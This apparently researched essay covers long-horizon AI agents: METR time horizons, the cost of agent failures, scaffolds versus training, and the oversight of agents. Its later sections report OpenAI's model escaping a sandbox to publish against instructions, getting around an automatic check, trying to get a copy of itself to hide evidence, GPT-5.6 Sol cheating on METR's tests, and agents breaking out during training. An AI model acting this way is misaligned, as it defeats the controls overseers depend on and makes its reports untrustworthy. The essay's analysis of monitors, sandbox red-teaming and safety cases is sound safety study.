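Time horizons have grown quickly. The first four rows below come from METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), which re-estimated 14 models on a revised set of tasks. A correction in March lowered the estimates for recent models by up to 20%. METR measured the last two models later.

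| Model | Release | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | About 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | Tested in March 2026 | At least 16 hours |

The last figure is a lower bound. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that values above 16 hours are unreliable with that set of tasks.

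Equal multiples on this scale don't represent equal progress either. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) recalculated the horizons from 228 tasks and 26 models, without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Between about 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks were hardly harder for the models. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. The multiples overstate early progress relative to later progress, and they understate the gains since 2025.

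All this favours the shorter forecasts. Erdil had thought the systems of 2030 might still lose coherence over long chains of thought. But software could score most of METR's tasks. Models did worse than humans at scoring philosophical arguments, one of the judgement tasks in METR's November update, according to Newsroom America. Much remote work depends on this kind of judgement, and we can't tell from a horizon measured on programming tasks how soon models will manage it.

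### Use inside companies

AI companies have the newest models and staff who know how to use them, so they should see the benefits first. METR examined internal data at Anthropic between August and October 2026. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's estimate that the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed roughly 80% of the speedup to the use of AI, though that share is very uncertain.

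Anthropic's researchers told METR that they used the models mainly as assistants, and that fully autonomous contributions did not yet drive the research. In informal polls, employees estimated that the latest model let them work up to 12 times faster. METR gave these estimates very little weight, partly because faster individuals don't make a whole company faster by the same factor. Outsiders can't check much of this, since Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful.

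OpenAI's agents also still need a lot of help. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) reports that people had to intervene in more than half of the 4-to-8-hour tasks that the agents completed successfully. If an agent succeeded on 80% of such tasks, it would have finished fewer than 40% of them without help. A firm that wants to leave an agent running overnight needs to know the share of tasks it finishes without help.

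Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* uses data published by OpenAI and Google to argue that horizons on real work are far shorter than METR's chart suggests. He writes that OpenAI's internal horizon at 80% success grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than extrapolations of that chart predict. He attributes the difference to benchmark designers choosing tasks that a program can mark as right or wrong, which leaves out much of the mess of ordinary work.

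That is probably right about the level, but company records are a poor guide to the trend. Cotra and Narayanan, in *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, discuss a similar problem with counting how many real software issues AI solves. Once a model can handle one type of issue, people give it all the issues of that type, so the ones left over are those it can't solve. If OpenAI's staff hand over harder jobs as the models improve, the measured success rate could stay flat. METR's fixed set of tasks avoids this problem but has the one that Naam describes.

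Adoption elsewhere has grown gradually. The share of firms telling the US Census Bureau that they use AI rose from 18% to 22% in eight months, according to the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis and the economist Alex Tabarrok, both writing in August 2026. McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* found that 40% of companies with revenue above $1 billion were expanding their use of agents, up from 27% a year earlier. The share reporting any effect on operating profit stayed at 37%.

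These figures fit both Aschenbrenner's forecast and Erdil's, so adoption so far doesn't show which is right. Aschenbrenner expects a jump only once firms can buy a drop-in worker, which they can't yet do, and he expects them to be slow to exploit the models that come before it. Erdil expects gradual change.

### What one finished job costs

An agent that fails half the time can still be worth using if failures are cheap to spot. In 2025, Toby Ord proposed a simple model for working this out. He assumed that an agent is equally likely to fail in any minute of a task, however far it has got. This is the compounding formula for small errors, with time in place of steps. If $T_{50}$ is the 50% time horizon, the chance of completing a task of length $t$ is

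$$S(t) = 2^{-t/T_{50}}$$

The longest task with a success rate of at least $s$ is then

$$t = T_{50}\,\log_2(1/s)$$

An agent with a 10-hour horizon would succeed 80% of the time on tasks that take 3.2 hours, and 99% of the time only on tasks that take under 9 minutes. So an agent that can often do a full day's work is dependable only for very short jobs.

A 40-hour task is four times the horizon, so the agent completes it once in $2^4 = 16$ attempts on average. Each attempt has a running cost $a$ and a checking cost $v$, because nobody knows in advance which one will succeed:

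$$\text{cost per success} = \frac{a + v}{S(t)}$$

Suppose an expert charges $100 an hour and would do the job for $4,000. An agent's attempt costs $200 to run, and the expert needs four hours to check it, which costs $400. Sixteen attempts cost $9,600. Even if running the agent were free, the checks would cost $6,400. If automatic tests could replace the expert's checks at no extra cost, the total would fall to $3,200 and the agent would be cheaper. This may be one reason agents caught on first in programming.

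Checking partway through saves even more. If the job splits into four 10-hour parts, each part takes two attempts on average. Eight attempts at $50 each, with a one-hour check after each, cost $1,200. Dividing the job and writing instructions for each part might take the expert a day, or $800, which would bring the total to $2,000, half the original price. But this only works if someone can judge each part before the others exist, and people discover many bad design decisions only after the rest of the project depends on them.

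If the expert's checks are imperfect, a low success rate makes approved results less trustworthy, as well as requiring more attempts. Suppose the expert recognises every good result but misses one failure in ten. In 160 attempts at the full 40-hour task, 10 succeed and 150 fail, and the expert wrongly accepts 15 of the failures, so 60% of the 25 accepted results are wrong. In 160 attempts at the 10-hour parts, 80 succeed and the expert wrongly accepts 8 of the 80 failures, so only 9% of the accepted results are wrong.

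### Does failure become less likely as a task goes on?

Gus Hamilton questioned Ord's assumption of a constant failure rate. An agent that has understood a program and got its tests running may be less likely to fail in the next hour than it was in the first. Hamilton fitted METR's data with a *Weibull* curve, which adds one parameter, $\kappa$:

$$S(t) = 2^{-(t/T_{50})^{\kappa}}$$

With $\kappa = 1$, this is Ord's model. With a smaller $\kappa$, the failure rate falls as the task goes on. Hamilton's estimates were about 0.6 to 0.9 for leading models and 0.37 for humans. Both curves fit the available data about equally well, and Ord has since said that Hamilton is probably right. For an agent with a 10-hour horizon, the difference looks like this:

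| | Constant failure rate | Falling failure rate ($\kappa = 0.7$) |
|---|---|---|
| Longest task at 99% success | 8.7 minutes | 1.4 minutes |
| Longest task at 80% success | 3.2 hours | 2.0 hours |
| Chance of completing a 40-hour task | 6% | 16% |
| Average attempts at a 40-hour task | 16 | 6.2 |
| Cost per success in the example above | $9,600 | $3,700 |

Under Hamilton's model, the agent is slightly cheaper than the expert on the 40-hour task. But the model also predicts more failures on short tasks, because both curves pass through 50% at 10 hours and a falling failure rate puts more of the failures at the start. Agents therefore look more useful to a firm that wants a prototype in a week, but less useful to one that needs 99 out of 100 invoices paid correctly.

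The average number of attempts is also only valid if retrying helps. If the failure rate falls as a task goes on, the agent might be getting better at the task as it works, or the tasks might be a mix of easy and impossible ones. Agents fail early on the impossible tasks, so the tasks still running later are mostly easy. In the extreme case, a 16% success rate could mean that the agent always completes about one task in six and never completes the others, so retrying those would not help. Running the same tasks many times would show which explanation is closer to the truth, and a firm could do this with a sample of its own work before committing to an agent.

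The doubling trend gives a rough idea of how long the remaining improvement might take. Suppose the horizon starts at 16 hours and doubles every four months, the rate that Newsroom America gives for METR's original plot. Under a constant failure rate, models would complete 40-hour tasks 50% of the time after about five months, 80% after a year and 99% after two and a half years. With $\kappa = 0.7$, reaching 99% would take well over three years. Both estimates extend curves past the range where METR trusts its measurements, and they apply only to the kind of task it tested. Even so, they show how a firm that needs near-perfect results could reasonably wait years longer than one that can tolerate failures.

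### What an employer still has to supply

Suppose a company wants an agent to process suppliers' invoices. In 2023, a developer would have written code to extract the amounts, look up each order, compare the two and draft an email about any mismatch, with a separate prompt for each step. A trained agent can work out most of that sequence from a description of the job.

| Cost | What trained agents take over | What is left for the company |
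|---|---|---|
| Scripting the steps | Choosing and ordering them | Stating the goal and its limits |
| Handling errors | Diagnosing and fixing errors that show up in tool results | Catching a payment that went through to the wrong account |
| Connecting software | Using command lines and, less reliably, ordinary applications | Providing connections where the agent can't manage alone |
| Access rights | Nothing | Deciding which accounts the agent may use and how much it may spend |
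| Local knowledge | Reading documents and keeping notes | Recording what nobody has written down, and correcting old notes |
| Checking | Running tests where they exist | Judging everything else |
| Liability | Nothing | Bearing the loss when a payment is wrong |

Choosing an agent's access rights means trading off staff time against risk. An agent that can only draft payments is safe, but someone has to approve each one, which may take up much of the time the agent was supposed to save. If the company lets it pay bills under $500 by itself, staff have fewer payments to approve, but the company could lose more money. The second arrangement becomes more attractive as agents become more capable, but the company still has to decide how much it is willing to lose.

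Aschenbrenner's forecast looks weakest so far on local knowledge. He thought a very long context might be enough to onboard a model. Current agents can read a company's documents, but a new employee also learns things like which supplier always bills in two parts, often by making a mistake first. To learn such things, an agent needs reliable notes or lasting changes to its weights, and both still have serious problems. Computer use has also lagged behind long reasoning, which improved through RL, much as he guessed.

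Liability affects how much checking is worthwhile. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, argues in his conversation with Cotra that the consequences of errors explain much of why agents work well for some tasks and not others. In his experience, tools that write research reports have been more useful than agents that shop, because a reader can discard a bad report but a wrong purchase costs money. By this reasoning, agents can be adopted for one job years before they are adopted for another of equal difficulty.

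### Can testing go faster than the real world?

Narayanan also thinks the outside world limits how fast useful agents can develop. Real organisations are full of rare cases that no developer anticipates. He accepts that a model can learn to handle them without special code, but says it will often have to learn by doing real tasks in real organisations. Developers then have to wait for the failures to occur, and customers may not want to suffer them. Cotra gives self-driving cars and travel booking as examples.

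The limit would matter much less if practice in games, programming and simulations carried over to such work. Narayanan agrees that strong transfer, or convincing simulations, would count against his view. An agent that could reliably plan a wedding would also count against it, even if the agent were too slow and expensive to sell, because he doesn't expect cost to remain a barrier for long. At the time of the conversation, he had seen nothing to suggest that more computing power alone would produce that reliability.

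Experiments since then partly support both sides. GPT-6 Astra's success in the ARC-AGI-3 games is a form of the transfer Cotra has in mind. But Xi and colleagues saw little transfer between environments in small models, and an agent can make thousands of harmless mistakes in a game but not with a wedding. Developers can imitate the software a company uses much more easily than they can imitate its customers and staff.

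Cotra's main reply is that the average firm may be the wrong place to look, because the first large effects need only one organisation willing to move quickly. Replacing the last job in a field, by contrast, has to wait for the most cautious hospital or law firm. She worries most about AI companies, which could use agents almost entirely for their own research and so change little elsewhere until the systems were very powerful. Narayanan expects the effects outside these companies to be gradual whatever happens inside them, partly because jobs shift towards tasks AI can't yet do.

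They did agree on what evidence would matter. Cotra asked Narayanan what he would think if AI companies were rapidly giving their systems as much authority as a team leader, including control over purchasing and large sums of money. He said this would substantially change his views. METR's study of Anthropic is the closest anyone has come to checking whether this is happening. It found that researchers still used the models mostly as assistants, with signs that autonomous work would soon play a larger part.

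## What does it change about supervising a model?

Someone running BabyAGI in 2023 could read its task list between rounds and delete an item before the model acted on it. An agent trained on whole tasks may take hundreds of steps after a single request, and its training has shaped which steps it tries and when it gives up. A supervisor therefore has fewer natural points to step in, and depends more on what the agent learned from its rewards.

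### Agency in the scaffold or in the weights

According to one argument from 2023, scaffolds were a safer way to build agents than training. A base model has no task of its own, but it could imitate a goal-directed character from its training text, developers could train it to succeed at tasks, or a scaffold could supply the goal and divide up the work. Training selects whatever behaviour scores well, and developers may not know what the model has come to aim at. With a scaffold, the goal is a sentence in a prompt that a person can edit, and every plan passes from one model call to the next as readable text. On this view, developers should train models for local qualities such as truthfulness, but not for success at large tasks in the outside world.

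In *Role Architectures* (2023), the engineer Eric Drexler applied a similar idea to organising work. He proposed giving models bounded roles, such as suggesting a plan, criticising it or carrying out one step, with fixed inputs and a fixed set of permitted actions. People would choose between the plans. The model would normally start each task fresh, and any lasting memory should be in a form that people can audit. Models could still contribute to ambitious work, since writing a long-term plan can itself be a short task. Drexler also assumed that models would occasionally make serious mistakes, so he wanted the stakes of any single action to be low.

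For the invoice job, one call to the model might match each bill to an order, and a second might check the matches for errors. A clerk would then approve the batch before the company paid the bills. A trained agent could do the whole job in one run, so the company would have to add those stopping points itself.

But readable text can be misleading about how it was produced. BabyAGI's log recorded temperatures that the model had never looked up. The written reasoning in RAGEN's Sokoban runs probably had little effect on the moves, since a model did about as well without it. A scaffold's log shows what passes between calls, but not the computation inside each one. As models improve, they do more of a task within a single call, so the log shows less of how the task was done.

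Drexler's argument also relied on base models having no goals, because their training rewards only prediction. He noted that training on human ratings could create strong preferences, and the agents on sale in 2026 have had much more reinforcement learning than that. Putting such a model in a scaffold with readable steps doesn't undo its training. If the model had learned an aim its supervisors would reject, it might write misleading steps.

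Agents without task training can be harmful too. Drexler conceded that language models can easily play deceptive or power-seeking characters, since their training text includes many stories about such machines. And if a supervisor can rewrite an agent's goal, so can anyone else who runs the software. According to *The Agency Overhang*, within a day of AutoGPT's release somebody had told it to cause as much destruction and suffering as possible. AutoGPT's incompetence probably limited the damage, but that protection disappears as models improve.

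The 2023 argument is strongest where it relies on limited access, low stakes and human approval at set points, which don't depend on the model's motives. A company can impose all three on a trained agent, but they take up staff time, so there is constant pressure to relax them.

### How reward teaches an agent to keep going

Suppose a rule blocks the obvious next step in a training task. The agent can stop and tell the user, try other permitted methods, or break the rule. If only finished tasks earn reward, stopping earns none. If permitted methods succeed 5% of the time, breaking the rule succeeds 30% of the time, and the scoring doesn't detect the violation, the policy gradient favours breaking the rule, although nobody intended it.

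Suppose a monitor catches a share $q$ of the violations and sets their reward to zero. The average reward for breaking the rule is then $0.3(1-q)$, which falls below 0.05 only if the monitor catches more than 83% of violations. If each caught violation instead earns −1, the average is $0.3(1-q) - q$, and catching about 19% is enough. A penalty makes an imperfect monitor far more effective, but training will still favour any kind of violation that the monitor misses. Stopping to ask for permission still earns nothing, so a developer who wants an agent to ask has to reward asking.

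This doesn't require the model to have a goal beyond the task. The reward comes at the end of a rollout, and rollouts in the published training runs last hours. The simplest expectation is therefore a model that pushes hard to finish its current job, rather than one that pursues its own plan for years, though pushing hard to finish can still do damage.

### OpenAI's long-horizon model

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes this problem in a model built to work by itself for very long periods. About two months earlier, the company had announced that the model had disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, a claim about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. When earlier models reached the limits of their *sandbox*, an environment that restricts what an agent can access, they usually stopped and returned to the user,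 but this model often kept trying.

In one internal test, the model worked on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible, and found a significant improvement. Staff had told it to post its results only to Slack, a workplace chat service, but it followed the contest's instructions, which ask entrants to submit publicly on GitHub. After about an hour, it found a weakness in the sandbox and made the submission. Earlier models had given up on that step. Publishing a better training method did little harm, but it could not be undone. Although OpenAI quickly closed the entry, other entrants had already seen it, and six later record submissions cite it.

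In another case, the model found that other systems had private solutions to its problem and tried to retrieve them. An automatic check blocked the attempt. The model then found a way around the check and wrote, both to the user and in its reasoning, that the workaround was meant to get past it.

The company's existing tests had missed such failures. Short tests can miss them because they give an agent few attempts. Suppose an agent tries to get past a restriction every five minutes, and each attempt has a 0.1% chance of working. A ten-minute test allows two attempts, so 100 such tests would have an 82% chance of showing no breach. A ten-hour run allows 120 attempts, so about 11 of 100 such runs would have a breach. An agent that learned from its failed attempts would succeed more often.

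Long runs also defeat controls that check one action at a time, because steps that look acceptable separately can combine into a sequence nobody would approve. For example, an agent with permission to read a customer list, write summaries and update a public web page could put the customers' details on that page.

OpenAI paused access and made four changes before restoring it to a limited group. It built new tests from the incidents it had seen. It also trained the model to remember instructions during long rollouts, after finding that its models got worse at this as rollouts lengthened. This supports the case for training, because an agent that forgets a restriction is unsafe even if its notes are readable. Finally, it added a monitor that examines the whole session and can pause it, and gave users a better view of what the model had done.

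OpenAI tested the new safeguards by replaying a small set of the situations where the model had misbehaved. The safeguards caught considerably more than before, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be of low severity. One miss was a command that would have stopped every process the model had permission to stop. It did no damage only because it happened to time out before it could run. The replay used situations that had prompted the safeguards, so it is a weak test of how they would handle a new kind of failure. When OpenAI published its account in July, it had seen no serious circumvention in the several weeks since restoring access.

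A monitor that can pause sessions will sometimes pause harmless ones. If it checks a session 1,000 times and each check has a 0.1% chance of a false alarm, it will pause 63% of harmless sessions at least once. OpenAI therefore lets users examine the alert and continue, and has since tuned the monitor to interrupt less often. But users who see mostly false alarms may stop examining the alerts before they continue.

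### When the model cheats on its evaluation

Longer tests would catch more of this behaviour, but it can also make the results unreliable. In June, METR (2026) tried to measure the time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol and detected more cheating than in any public model it had evaluated with its ReAct scaffold. METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits bugs in the test environment or uses a strategy the task forbids. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. The estimated horizon depended almost entirely on how METR scored attempts that involved cheating.

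| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range METR considers reliable |

Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* puts the lowest estimate roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and the highest at nearly seven working weeks. None of the three ways of handling attempts that involved cheating is satisfactory. Counting such an attempt as a failure can understate the model's ability, because it might have been able to solve the task honestly. Counting it as a success credits the model with work it didn't do, and discarding it left METR without data on several of the longest tasks. METR considers none of the figures robust. It concluded from the general trend and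 other benchmark scores, which OpenAI supplied, that the model was not far ahead of its rivals.

METR was somewhat reassured that the model misbehaved so openly, because if OpenAI could detect cheating, it would probably also detect something worse, such as systematic attempts to gain power. This reasoning is weaker if a model hides what it does, and the incidents OpenAI shared included attempts to get another copy of the model to conceal evidence. METR concludes that if a future model showed far less bad behaviour, it might be better behaved or better at avoiding detection. Outsiders can't tell which by testing the finished model, because they would need to know what happened in training.

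It also praised OpenAI for not training against the model's written reasoning. Suppose four attempts at a task include two honest failures and two successful shortcuts, and the model describes only one of the shortcuts in its reasoning. A grader that reads the reasoning would catch that one and score it zero. The rewards are then 1, 0, 0 and 0, and under GRPO the undisclosed shortcut gets an advantage of +1.73. Training would reinforce both the shortcut and the model's silence about it. A grader that can't see the reasoning might reward both shortcuts, but a separate monitor could still find the disclosed one by reading the reasoning.

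### Better scaffolds after release

Even an honest score from a long test applies only to the scaffold that the evaluator used. With $J_S(\theta)$ as the average reward of a model with parameters $\theta$ in scaffold $S$,

$$\max_{S\,\in\,\text{tested}} J_S(\theta)\ \le\ \max_{S\,\in\,\text{all}} J_S(\theta)$$

*The Agency Overhang* warned against relying on tests of a model alone, because they don't show what the model could do with scaffolds that nobody has written yet. Building a scaffold takes little computing power, and a model that programs well could help improve its own scaffold.

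Results on ARC-AGI-3 and Terminal-Bench 4 show that the choice of scaffold can make a large difference to a model's score. Claude Opus 5 solved only about half as many terminal tasks in the PI scaffold as in OpenHands, so a test in PI alone would have badly understated its ability. The tasks were puzzles and programming jobs, but memory and better tools would help with harmful long tasks for the same reasons.

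An evaluator can reduce the problem by testing in several strong scaffolds with generous budgets and leaving a margin for later improvement. Suppose a developer considers a model too dangerous to release if it could complete 60% of a set of harmful tasks. Opus 5's scores in PI and OpenHands differ by 27 percentage points. To allow for a later gain of that size, the developer would have to hold back any model that scored above 33% in its own tests. Nobody knows the right margin, and it probably differs between models, since GPT-6 Astra's scores on the same terminal tasks varied much less.

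The developer also has to repeat the tests when scaffolds improve. After a bad result, a developer that runs the model on its own computers can restrict access, but one that has published the weights, as Xiaomi did with MiMo, can't recall them.

This reverses part of the 2023 argument. Approval steps and readable task lists in a scaffold protect only the people who use that scaffold, and someone else can run the same model without them. If a model learns in training to respect limits, it keeps that tendency in other scaffolds, though they can weaken it. METR believes its scaffold's prompts and the wording of its tasks may affect how often a model cheats.

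### Risks during training

Tests before release also come too late for some risks. During RL training, unlike next-token prediction, the model runs commands and uses tools, so a mistake can affect real systems if the training environment isn't fully isolated from them. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* points out that models in development may not yet have completed their safety training.

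A training run can include so many attempts that even a rare event is likely to happen at least once. If each of the roughly 750,000 rollouts in Xiaomi's main run had a one-in-a-million chance of an escape, the chance of at least one would be 53%. An escape that helped the agent finish its task could earn reward, so training might make further escapes more likely.

OpenAI paused RL twice in 2026 because of such risks. In July, its agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) links the first pause to this incident and to early evidence that Astra might reach the "Critical" level of hacking ability in the company's safety policy. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* reports that RL on models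 intended for release stopped for two weeks and the largest planned run stayed on hold while OpenAI tested its safeguards on smaller ones. That hold ended on 28 August, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*.

The second pause followed an incident on 20 September, when a model in training used a configuration error to get limited internet access. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the company as saying it restarted RL and internal use of the models on 1 October.

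Meanwhile, OpenAI had set teams of agents to attack its own containment. They found previously unknown flaws that let them escape sandboxes, move between systems and reach the internet. After repairs, the company said it had found no route to the internet that agents could "trivially exploit" while evading its monitors, so routes that take more effort may remain. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), METR and the research group Redwood Research had also found several weaknesses in a review earlier in the year. One could have hidden hundreds of an agent's actions from the monitors. OpenAI told the reviewers it had patched the weaknesses that affected its working safeguards, but the reviewers had not verified this.

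OpenAI's training environments for its leading models now have no live internet connection. IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese report on the company's November safety policy, adds that a central control can halt the output of research jobs within 35 seconds of a stop order. That would be fast enough to stop an agent that needs an hour to find a way out, provided that somebody notices. The drawback of isolation is that an agent that practises only on stored copies of websites gets less experience of the live ones it will use later. The risk of an agent getting out also returns after training. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* treats internal use as a separate stage, in which staff may connect a model to the internet and company systems, and the company relies more on the model's alignment and on monitoring.

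### Safety cases before RL

In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring structured safety documentation before a developer continues any frontier RL run. Ideally, the documentation would be a *safety case*, a structured argument from evidence that the risks are acceptable, like those used for aircraft and nuclear plants. The company calls this an aspiration and acknowledges that safety cases for AI can't yet be as rigorous as those in other industries.

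The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* describes what the evidence would cover. Developers would remove tasks that reward cheating, keep graders from seeing the model's reasoning, and track how often the model recognises that it is in a test. They would use partly trained versions of the model to attack the sandbox, and store transcripts where no agent could alter them. A live monitor would alert a person on call and could pause the run. In IT之家's version, *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, the run would also stop if nobody answered an urgent alert in time. Several senior managers would review each case, and any one could veto the run. If a model turned out to be misaligned, developers would also have to trace where else they had used it, because it could have passed on its faults to another model whose work it had graded.

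These guidelines cover RL training only, so a sound case for a run is weak evidence of how the finished model will behave in a customer's scaffold. Outside checks are important because the managers with a veto also work for the company that wants the model. In November, OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that METR will examine alignment and monitoring in the company's largest RL run, with access to some of the internal material that outsiders had lacked.

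The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that their access falls short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September. The terms for publishing results, however, look better than before. When METR evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions based on confidential information, though METR says none of its conclusions were changed. Apollo Research, another of the four, says OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential details but can't do so merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo still can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently.
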